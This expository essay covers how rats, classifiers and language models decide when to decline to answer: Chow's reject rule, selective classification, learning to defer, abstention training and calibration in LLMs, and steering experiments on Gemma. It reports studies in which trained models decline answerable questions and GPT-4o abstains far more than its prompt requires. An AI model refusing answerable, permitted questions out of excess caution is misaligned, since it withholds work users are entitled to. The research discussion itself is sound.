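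Experimenters can separate some of these quantities by varying reward size. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Single neurons in rat medial prefrontal cortex encode decision variables*, rats judged trains of clicks and then waited for rewards of different sizes. They waited longer when they were more confident and also when the reward was larger. Some neurons tracked confidence, some tracked reward size, and some tracked the two combined.

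This separates how likely the reward is from how large it is, but the reward was still likely exactly when the rat was right. An experimenter could break that link by rewarding nine in ten correct choices at the left port and only five in ten at the right. When the evidence was equally strong, a signal about correctness would then be the same at both ports, but a signal about the chance of water would be higher at the left.

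Fleming also distinguishes uncertainty about the world from confidence in one's own decision. He regards LIP activity as an example of the first and the rodent orbitofrontal cortex as a candidate site for the second. He argues that an opt-out task doesn't tell the two apart, because an animal could use either to solve it.

In a 2018 brain-scanning experiment, Bang and Fleming tried to separate people's confidence in a decision from the clarity of what they saw. Participants watched moving dots, then saw a line and judged whether the dots had moved clockwise or anticlockwise of it. Even when the motion was clear, the decision could be hard if the line was close to the dots' direction. Activity in visual and parietal areas varied with the clarity of the motion, while activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex varied with confidence in the choice.

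Confidence in a choice therefore depends on more than how clear the stimulus was. However, it could still be about the stimulus rather than the animal's own judgement, because the probability that the dots moved clockwise of the line also depends on both the clarity of the motion and the position of the line. The same ambiguity applies to the rats. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex shows that a rat can lose the use of its confidence while keeping its ability to choose. But a rat with that region intact might wait either because it represents its judgement as probably correct or because it represents the smell as probably more one odour than the other.

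## How do classifiers decide when not to answer?

Engineers worked out when a machine should decline to answer almost four decades before Smith and others tested Natua the dolphin. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to C.-K. Chow, who in 1957 was studying machines that read characters. These machines are classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here letters and digits. Chow's machine could also output a rejection instead of a character.

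Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. Call the probability of the most likely class p. If the machine answers, it should name that class, and it will be wrong with probability 1 − p. Answering therefore costs 1 − p on average, while rejecting always costs d. Rejecting is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than d, so the machine should reject when

p < 1 − d.

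Under Chow's rule, a classifier answers only if the probability of its most likely answer is at least 1 − d, where d is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. For example, if misreading a character costs a dollar and paying a clerk to read it costs 20 cents, d is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. Suppose a smudged character has a 70% probability of being an O, 25% of being a Q and 5% of being a C. Answering "O" would cost 30 cents on average, so the machine should leave it to the clerk. If another character has an 85% probability of being an O, answering would cost only 15 cents on average, so the machine should answer.

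*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a classifier doesn't need the exact probability to follow Chow's rule. When d is 0.2, it only has to determine whether p is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A coarse estimate of p could therefore be enough to follow the rule perfectly.

The rule depends on accurate probabilities near the threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 dealt with cases where the underlying distributions are fully known. A real classifier has to estimate them from examples. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A classifier that overestimates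 the probability of an O might then require an estimate of 90% to answer "O" but only 80% to answer "Q".

### The simulated rat follows Chow's rule

The payoff model that Jozefowiez and colleagues fitted to the rats has the same form. The simulated rat answers only when its chance of being right is above about 0.73, which is Chow's threshold when d is 0.27. This d comes from the value of the food. If a right answer is worth one unit, a wrong answer loses all of it and declining loses about 0.27. The rat's dislike of risk affects only d, which would otherwise be 0.5.

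The critics' model of the animal and the abstaining classifier also use the same probability. *Metacognition in animals* uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely the noise is to have been short, given how it sounded. The model is therefore an optimal abstaining classifier, given noisy hearing and a preference for guaranteed food.

This weakens the model as evidence against monitoring, because an animal that monitored its uncertainty perfectly, with the same hearing and preferences, would decline on the same trials. Jozefowiez and colleagues also write that there is "no room for uncertainty" in their model, because it always picks the response with the highest payoff. That is true of its responses, but the probabilities behind them still express uncertainty.

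But the match doesn't mean that real rats use Bayes' theorem, since a rat could learn the average payoffs directly from experience. It also doesn't mean that a classifier, or a rat that behaves like one, represents its own uncertainty. In Chow's rule, p is both the probability that the character is an O and the probability that the answer "O" is right, and the machine makes the same decision under either description.

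### Coverage and risk

It can be hard to quantify how bad an error is. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that may hand control back to the driver. People may find it easier to say what error rate they would tolerate, or what share of inputs the system has to handle.

El-Yaniv and Wiener use the term "selective classifier" for a classifier that may decline to answer. They describe it by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. Moving the threshold for answering changes both, and plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

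Suppose a classifier labels ten images and gets seven right. Sorted from most to least confident, its mistakes come fifth, eighth and tenth. Answering only the most confident ones gives this curve:

| Images answered | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk | Lowest possible risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |
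| 9 | 2 | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows what the same classifier would achieve if it were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one. The error rate doesn't rise steadily as the classifier answers more images. Someone who can accept 15% errors should let this classifier answer seven images, even though its error rate on only five would exceed that limit.

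Chosen and forced trials give two points on such a curve. If GPT-4o had ranked all its correct original answers above its wrong ones, it would have made no errors when answering the same share of trivia questions it chose to answer, 43.4%.

*On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* showed that setting a penalty d for rejection and setting a maximum error rate lead to the same class of optimal strategies. Setting a maximum error rate therefore implicitly sets a value of d.

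El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked whether a classifier could avoid errors altogether. If the training examples are all labelled correctly, it can do so by answering only when every rule that fits them gives the same answer. For example, if the longest "short" sound in training lasted 3.6 seconds and the shortest "long" one lasted 4.4, the boundary could be anywhere between them, so the classifier declines sounds in that gap. This strategy gives the highest coverage possible without errors, and it needs no confidence score. However, when the classifier must draw a straight boundary through data with many features, it would have to decline everything for some distributions of the data.

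### What teaches a classifier to decline?

In the simplest design, the classifier declines to answer when a score it already produces falls below a threshold. The last step of most neural-network classifiers, called softmax, turns the network's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the largest of these as the confidence score for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked about 5,000 labelled images that the network had not trained on by this score, then searched for a threshold that would keep the error rate below a chosen target with 99.9% certainty. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of a fresh set of images and got 0.9% of those wrong. It would have got about 6.5% wrong if it had answered everything.

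Nothing in this network's training teaches it to decline. It learns only to name the right class, and the researchers add the threshold afterwards.

A confidence threshold fails when the classifier is confidently wrong in some region. Suppose a classifier can learn only a single cut-off and calls patients ill if their temperature is above 37.5 °C. A dangerously cold patient at 33 °C is far below the cut-off, so the classifier confidently answers "healthy". In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes and colleagues (2016) instead trained the classifier together with a separate rejection function, which could take a different form. Such a function could learn to reject all temperatures below 35 °C. As Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) describe this type of design, training explicitly penalizes abstention. Each accepted error carries a larger penalty than a rejection, so the rejection function learns to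 decline where the classifier tends to be wrong.

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) built a single network in which one output, or head, names the class and another, the selection head, decides whether to answer. Training minimizes the network's error on the images it accepts, plus a penalty if it accepts too few. The penalty is 32 times the square of the shortfall, so a network that should accept 80% of images but accepts only 70% gets a penalty of 32 × 0.1², or 0.32. The selection head learns to decline images that would add too much error, even though no image is labeled "decline".

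Geifman and El-Yaniv compare this to an exam in which students may choose five questions out of ten. A student who studies only the five easiest topics may do better than one who studies them all. But a network that ignored hard images from the start might never learn the basic visual features it needs, so a third head classifies every image during training. At 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet got 0.86% of its answers wrong, compared with 1.05% for a softmax threshold on a standard network. However, each target coverage requires training a new network.

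*Deep Gamblers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) treats abstaining as an extra class with its own payoff. The network splits a stake of 1 between the classes and a reserve. It gets back the reserve plus its bet on the right class multiplied by a payoff o, and training maximises the average logarithm of this total. The logarithm penalises large losses more heavily, so the network does best by reserving more when the answer is uncertain.

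For example, with ten classes and a payoff o of 2.2, the best split keeps 18% of the stake in reserve if one class has a probability of 90% and the other nine share the rest equally. The reserve rises to 73% if the top probability is 60%, and to the whole stake if it is 40%. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), the classifier answers if o times the largest bet is more than the reserve. In this example, it answers when the top probability is above 62.5%, as it would under Chow's rule with d at 0.375.

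The network is again trained only on the right class and the payoff, and this training can fail. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with o below 6.3 from the start ended up abstaining on everything. An untrained network is right about one time in ten, so at low payoffs every bet loses on average, which may be why these networks never started to learn. Liu and colleagues solved this by first training the network without the option to abstain, much as Natua learned to classify tones before he got a third paddle.

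Their network had a lower error rate than SelectiveNet at 80% coverage (0.66%) but a higher one at 70% (0.43% against 0.32%). It was also more accurate when it answered everything, so some of its advantage may come from better classification rather than better abstention.

### Deferring to someone else

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes a classifier that can hand an input to an expert. The training data include examples of the expert's decisions, which show when the expert tends to be right. The method uses a loss function to train both the classifier and the rejector, which decides when to hand over. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, this loss function leads to the best policy for handing over.

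With deferral, the penalty for declining depends on the input. If the expert would be right with probability e, and consulting the expert carries no penalty, deferring has an expected loss of 1 − e. The classifier should therefore defer when p, its own probability of being right, is less than e. A model that is 80% sure about a scan should defer to a radiologist who gets such scans right 90% of the time. But if the model is 60% sure about a blurred scan that the radiologist would get right only 55% of the time, it should answer.

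This model answers the scan on which it has lower confidence and declines the one on which its confidence is higher. It could be less accurate on the scans it answers than on all scans. It would then fail the standard tests for metacognition in animals despite making the best decisions available, because those tests assume that declining is worth about the same on every trial.

### Do learned rejectors beat a simple threshold?

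The advantages reported in 2019 have not held up well in wider comparisons. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compared many methods. On one dataset, at a target coverage of 90%, the error rate was 6.6% for Deep Gamblers, 7.1% for SelectiveNet and 6.4% for a softmax threshold, each plus or minus about half a percentage point. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) also reports that confidence scores learned in training do not outperform simple scores taken from the classifier.

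Simple scores still leave considerable room for improvement. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured the gap between how well real classifiers perform and how well they would perform if they ranked their answers perfectly. Some of the gap is unavoidable because some images are ambiguous even to the best possible classifier. Some comes from a weak classifier or too little data, and some from confidence that ranks the answers badly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a standard recalibration method made confidence match accuracy more closely but hardly changed the gap, because it left the ranking almost intact. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

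Rabanser and Papernot also describe a way to check whether a classifier's confidence misses usable information about its errors. A researcher trains a second model to predict those errors. If the second model predicts them better than the classifier's confidence does, the confidence missed some usable information.

Extra information can also make the ranking worse. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested whether it helps to use the network's internal features to measure how far an image lies from the typical image of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.923. Distance alone scored 0.822, and a combination of softmax confidence, distance and entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes) scored 0.881. This is modest evidence from a single training run on clean images, but it fits the broader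 pattern.

The same experiment shows that guaranteeing an error rate can mean leaving more images unanswered when labelled images are scarce. Gogulapati had 1,000 images for setting thresholds and a target error rate of 5%. The best rule answered 84.8% of the test images and got only 2.1% of those wrong. With about 5,000 images and the same target, Geifman and El-Yaniv's network had answered 96.0% and got 4.9% of those wrong. Part of the difference comes from Gogulapati's correction for comparing 315 possible rules, but a small sample also requires a stricter threshold.

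### Inputs unlike the training data

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to decline. An input may be ambiguous, like a character that could be an O or a Q, or it may be novel, very different from anything in the training data. A confidence threshold is suited to ambiguity but can miss novelty. If a faulty thermometer reads 60 °C, the classifier in the earlier example will be almost certain that the patient is ill, because it has to divide its probability between "ill" and "healthy" and 60 is far above the cut-off.

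Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on cancer scans from a hospital that had not supplied any training data. As the images became less like the training data, the classifiers fell further short of a perfect ordering and became "over-confidently wrong". Abstention then no longer separated the easy images from the hard ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee doesn't apply here, because it holds only when new inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to set the threshold.

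Liu and colleagues had some success rejecting novel inputs in a small simulation. They trained a network on two overlapping clusters of points and tested it on a third cluster elsewhere. Their network rejected the new points about as readily as those on the boundary between the original clusters, while an entropy-based method rejected them only after discarding most of the other data. But the new cluster was centred equally far from the two old ones, where even an ordinary classifier should have low confidence, so a cluster far out on one side would have been a harder test.

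Distance may be more useful for novel inputs than it was for Gogulapati's clean images. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) score an input by comparing its distance from training examples that the classifier got right with its distance from those it got wrong. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that they found abstention was more robust to changes in the inputs when they combined this score with the classifier's outputs. Gogulapati used a cruder measure of distance and tested no changed inputs, so the two results don't conflict.

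No method can guarantee accurate answers to every input after an arbitrary change in the data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that any such guarantee must either assume something about how the data can change or let the system abstain. In theory, then, abstention is most valuable on unfamiliar inputs, but the system needs a way to detect them, and high confidence in a class doesn't show that an input is familiar.

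A system can also have much less information to go on without becoming much less confident. *Explicit Abstention Knobs* tested one of Google's Gemini models on questions about videos, then again with two-thirds of the frames removed. The model's confidence changed only modestly, although it still helped separate better answers from worse ones.

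## How are language models trained to abstain, and does the training carry over?

A language model can abstain by writing "I don't know," so it doesn't need a separate reject output. Training can make that reply more or less likely, depending on how the trainers score it.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. A model with a probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should abstain when

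p < k/(1 + k).

With no penalty for errors, k and the threshold are both 0, so the model should always guess. The threshold is 50% when k is 1 and 75% when k is 3. This is Chow's rule again, with the loss for an abstention set to 1/(1 + k) times the loss for an error.

### Tests that reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models guess so often because most tests set k at 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between training methods, but a method that teaches a model to abstain instead of guessing gains nothing on those nine, and it loses points whenever a guess would have been right.

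Language models start guessing in pretraining, when they learn to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. According to Kalai and colleagues, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could turn these errors into abstentions, but grading answers only as right or wrong gives developers little reason to do so.

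Simple arithmetic is enough to show that such grading rewards guessing. Establishing that the grading explains how current models behave is harder, and would require comparing otherwise identical models developed under different scoring rules.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each of 4,326 short factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. With GPT-5, this safeguard cut wrong answers from 44% of questions to 14%, but right answers also fell from 49% to 42%. It therefore lowers GPT-5's score when wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), but raises it from 5 to 28 points per hundred questions when each wrong answer loses one point (k = 1).

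When each question included the scoring rule, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four models lost points overall without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

Newer models do better on a similar test. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark of difficult factual questions with k set to 1, and the best models at the time scored only slightly above zero. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54 points per hundred questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and its Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.

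Fable 5.1 gets the most questions right, but it also gets many wrong. The published figures imply roughly these results for the two models, with scores for k = 0 and k = 3 added:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score at k = 0 | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Which model is better depends on how much an error matters. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of all those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%. This rate isn't enough to judge a model by, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In Artificial Analysis' results for an earlier version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

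### Training routes

In 2022, Kadavath and others at Anthropic added an output head to language models and trained it to estimate the probability that the model would answer a question correctly. They sampled many answers to each training question and checked them. If 12 out of 30 were right, they trained the head to output 40%. The estimates partly carried over to new kinds of questions but were less well calibrated on them.

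An uncertainty head can also work with a frozen language model, whose weights don't change. Trainers run the model on questions with known answers, record its internal activity and mark each answer right or wrong. They then train the head, a small network, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. In use, the system withholds an answer when the head rates it too unlikely to be right.

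Training a separate head on the model's internal activity leaves the model's answers unchanged, which is an advantage over retraining the model. But the head may learn which topics the model is bad at rather than whether it can answer a particular question. Even if the head succeeds, this shows only that the activity carries the information. The model may not use it, just as monkeys may not use the signal Zylberberg and Shadlen found in their neurons.

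Trainers can fine-tune a model to abstain by pairing questions it should decline with written abstentions, and training it to reproduce these along with ordinary answers. But the model can learn to decline too often. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 23,000 unanswerable problems and 57,000 answerable ones, then trained it further in maths. It got 76.7% of answerable test questions right, compared with 85.2% for a model they had trained to compare solutions. When the models were prompted to abstain where appropriate, the gap widened, with scores of 68.1% and 84.0%.

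In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring replies more likely. Trainers can give abstentions their own reward, so that "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tried this with 5,000 questions, some answerable and others with missing information or a false premise. They measured the result with F1, which combines the percentage of the model's abstentions that were warranted with the percentage of questions calling for abstention that it declined.

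Abstention training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's F1 score from 58.6 to 62.3 when the prompt did not explicitly tell it to abstain. Nearly nine in ten of the trained model's abstentions were warranted, but it still answered about half the questions it should have declined. With an explicit instruction to abstain where appropriate, it scored 74.9, and Li and colleagues conclude that its abstention depended largely on the prompt. The training did not create this dependence, since the gap between the two prompts was slightly larger beforehand (58.6 against 72.5).

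Their own method trains the model, before the usual maths training, to compare two written solutions to a problem and judge which is more trustworthy. It doesn't reward abstention. At 14 billion parameters, this gave an F1 of 66.4 without the instruction, compared with 62.5 for the abstention reward and 60.8 for maths training alone. At 4 billion, however, training on many more worked solutions scored 67.0, against 64.5 for comparing them.

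Training can also reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and others (2025), the model answers, reflects on its answer and then states a confidence. The penalty is the square of the gap between that confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On average, the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. A user can then choose how confident the model must be for its answer to be accepted. Li and colleagues object that the extra step takes time and often ends in a warning that the user can't act on.

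Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) reduced the report to a yes or no in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked the model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, asked whether it knew the answer. A right answer with a "yes" earned 2 points, a wrong answer with a "yes" earned nothing, and a "no" earned 1 point whatever the answer. "Yes" therefore has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is above 50%, the same threshold as with k at 1. If the score had depended only on the accuracy of the report, the model could have earned full marks by deliberately getting every question wrong and always replying "no".

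This reward depends on two separate conversations, so Park and colleagues made slightly altered copies of the model instead of using ordinary gradient training. They scored each copy and moved the model's weights towards those of the copies that scored best.

Before training, Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, replied "yes" for 23% of the questions it answered correctly and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, the figures were 71% and 31%. Its type-2 sensitivity, which measures how well the "yes" replies separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.29 to 1.02, slightly above the 0.94 of OpenAI's much larger GPT 5.2. Its accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, but this can't fully explain the gain in sensitivity, because an even smaller Qwen model's sensitivity rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly.

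### Paying for "I don't know"

Smith, Beran and others stopped giving animals food for declining a trial because an animal could earn the food without monitoring its own uncertainty. Rewarding a language model for abstaining creates the same problem.

Penalising errors can create the same incentive as rewarding abstention. Kalai and colleagues show that, when a right answer earns one point, giving half a point for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive as giving nothing for an abstention and deducting one point for an error (k = 1). Giving three-quarters of a point for an abstention is equivalent to deducting three points for an error (k = 3). The rats received six pellets for a right answer and three for declining, which corresponds to k = 1. In the training that Park and colleagues used, the two schemes are exactly the same because it standardises the scores before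 using them. Subtracting one point from every outcome would reduce the score for "no" to zero but would not affect the training.

This supports Jozefowiez and colleagues' view that researchers should look at what information a system uses rather than at its rewards. An engineer may not mind if a model abstains only because training rewarded it for abstaining, but good scores on familiar kinds of question don't show whether the model responds to its own lack of knowledge or to topics and wordings it often got wrong. New material is a better test, as it was for the monkeys that also used their opt-out responses in new tasks.

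### New subjects and new formats

According to *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), it is still unclear how post-training shapes such abilities. To examine one part of this question, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in each answer, then tested them on other subjects.

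To produce the training targets, they sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one came up, then looked up how often answers that consistent were right. If the most common answer made up eight of ten samples, and such answers were right 60% of the time, the model would learn to state a confidence of about 60%. Leaving out the look-up increased the calibration error by 0.27 but hardly changed the AUROC, because the ranking came from the consistency of the answers and the look-up only corrected the confidence values.

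On new questions from the subjects used in training, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.17 on average, although its answers were no more accurate. On three unfamiliar tests, the average rise was only 0.05. Some models also had joint training, in which they learned both to state a confidence and to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The results for GPT-4.1-mini on the unfamiliar tests were:

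| Test | Measure | Before training | Confidence training | Joint training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | AUROC | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Calibration error | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | Calibration error | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

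The ranking improved on every test, but the stated confidence matched accuracy less closely than before on TruthfulQA. A rule such as "answer only if at least 80% sure" could therefore work in one subject but not in another.

Training carried over less well to a new response format than to a new subject. Training GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence didn't make it better at choosing between questions, and training it to choose didn't improve its stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns these as separate routines rather than as two uses of a single signal. But the model could also have one signal and need separate training for each way of reporting it. Training on both tasks improved stated confidence in both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama, though it left Llama worse at choosing between questions than training on choices alone did. The monkeys that went from betting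 on perception to betting on memory didn't have this problem, because they could keep using the same response.

Park and colleagues report broader transfer. After they trained models on English trivia, the models' reports of whether they knew an answer also improved on other question sets and in other languages. The improvement carried over to a prompt that let the model reply "I don't know" instead of asking separately whether it knew.

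Park and colleagues' best control used made-up facts. A model can report fairly well whether it knows the answer to a trivia question by saying "yes" whenever the subject seems familiar, since it usually knows more about famous people. To test for this, they taught a model fictional facts, then trained its self-reports only on real trivia. The model still became better at reporting which fictional facts it knew. Real-world fame can't explain this improvement, although the model might still have responded to how familiar the fictional names had become.

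Li and colleagues tested whether abstention learned on maths problems carried over to questions with retrieved passages, some of which contradicted each other. The model was supposed to abstain when the passages left the answer unresolved. The 4-billion-parameter model did so 42.1% of the time before any training, though it also declined many questions it could have answered. Maths training cut the figure to 31.6%, and the abstention reward then raised it to 39.0%. The reward's effect therefore carried over to a new kind of problem, but it only partly reversed the drop caused by the maths training.

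Training on comparisons reached 35.1% here. It leads, with 67.8%, only if a question counts as passed when any of eight attempts succeeds. That standard is generous for abstention, because a user normally sees one reply.

### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. Li and colleagues also found little benefit from size on this benchmark, but they attribute this partly to errors in its labels.

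Their experiments suggest how reasoning training could do this damage. The maths training gave 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for putting the final answer in a valid format, but nothing for recognising that a problem had no correct answer. After this training, F1 without an abstention instruction fell by 1.2 to 2.6 points in three Qwen models and by 14.9 points in a smaller Llama model. When the models had first learned to compare solutions, F1 barely changed in the Qwen models and fell by only 4.9 points in the Llama model.

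Success on unanswerable questions is limited evidence of self-monitoring. If a question leaves out a necessary detail, nobody can answer it, so a model can decline by detecting the omission. Hampton's trials without a picture had a similar weakness, since the monkeys could see that there was nothing to remember. A trivia question that one model can answer and another can't is a better test, because the right response depends on what the model knows.

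A model that fails to abstain may still have detected the fault in a problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but often fail to abstain when it can't.

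## Do language models use their own confidence when they decline?

A language model can contain a signal of when it is likely to be wrong without using that signal to decide whether to answer. Two studies tested whether models use it, with designs borrowed from animal research. Kumaran and colleagues measured models' confidence, gave them a way to abstain, and then altered one model's internal activity to see whether this changed how often it abstained. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, had models choose between answering a question and passing it to a teammate.

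### Confidence before the option to abstain

In Phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues gave each model 1,000 trivia questions with four options and no way to decline. They measured confidence in two ways. Token-probability confidence was the rescaled probability of the option the model chose. For verbal confidence, they showed the model its own answer in a second prompt and asked it to choose one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Neither prompt mentioned abstaining.

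Phase 2 repeated the questions with "5" as an option to abstain, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its token-probability confidence from Phase 1 helped predict which questions it would decline. When confidence was ten points higher, GPT-4o was about 12 points less likely to abstain.

GPT-4o might instead have learned to decline certain kinds of question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues compared confidence with three other predictors: how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options in different orders, how closely the question matched text on Wikipedia, and a numerical summary of the question's topic and wording. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of them, so GPT-4o wasn't simply declining the questions it usually got wrong. But the summary of topic and wording captured only 23% of the variation between questions, so it could have missed a cue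 that GPT-4o used to decide when to decline.

According to the paper's fitted model, GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. This threshold is rough, because the published coefficients for confidence alone give about 56%. Other models' thresholds ranged from 38% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 74% for a DeepSeek model.

GPT-4o's confidence also predicted its errors less well than the AUROC of 0.90 in the paper's main text suggests. A supplementary table gives 0.75 for the test questions. At 0.75, GPT-4o would have got about 82% right, rather than nine in ten, if it had answered only the 43.4% of questions on which it was most confident. It actually got 69.1% right, so it still made poor use of this confidence measure when choosing which questions to answer.

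In Phase 4, the prompt told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated threshold, and otherwise to reply "5", which now meant asking an all-knowing model for advice. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence still helped predict when it would abstain. But it was far more cautious than the prompt required. On questions where its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of just 46%. The corresponding threshold for the DeepSeek model was 76%, much closer to what the prompt required.

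With the same prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. This let them study how Gemma's confidence affected its abstentions, but it also means that whether a model's confidence affects its abstentions may depend on the prompt's wording.

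### What did steering change?

Confidence could predict abstention without causing it. In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested for a causal link with activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. They needed access to that activity, so they used Gemma, whose weights are public:

1. They took Phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated a margin for each, the probability of its best answer minus the probability of "5".
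2. They chose 25 questions with a large margin and 25 with a small one, and averaged Gemma's activity just before it responded to each group.
3. They subtracted one average from the other to get a "high-confidence" direction. Its reverse was the "low-confidence" direction.
4. They added one or the other, at various strengths, while Gemma worked on 500 different questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Steering along this direction therefore has a large effect on abstention, but the direction may not represent confidence.

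One reason for doubt is that the margin between the best answer and "5" can be small either because no answer looks good or because "5" looks attractive for some other reason. The two groups differed in both ways. The average probability was 64% for the best answer and 12% for "5" in the large-margin group, compared with 29% and 27% in the small-margin group. Steering along the difference between the groups could therefore change Gemma's assessment of the answers, its tendency to choose "5", or both.

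Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. But they measured the shift as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of "5", the response for abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained when "5" was more probable than the best answer. The difference between these two probabilities therefore determined whether Gemma abstained, and a change in it would account for much of the effect whatever steering had done to confidence.

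If steering only made "5" more attractive, Kumaran and colleagues' measure would still show a change in confidence. Without steering, Gemma gave an average probability of 37% to the best answer and 25% to "5", which left 38% for the other three answers. If steering raised "5" to 45%, the four answers would share 55% instead of 75%, and the best one would fall to 27%. The measure would then show a 30-point shift in confidence. Yet the best answer would still have 49% of the four answers' combined probability, so Gemma's confidence in it relative to the other three would be unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues rescaled the four answers' probabilities to exclude "5" for another analysis, and doing so under steering would better test whether confidence moved.

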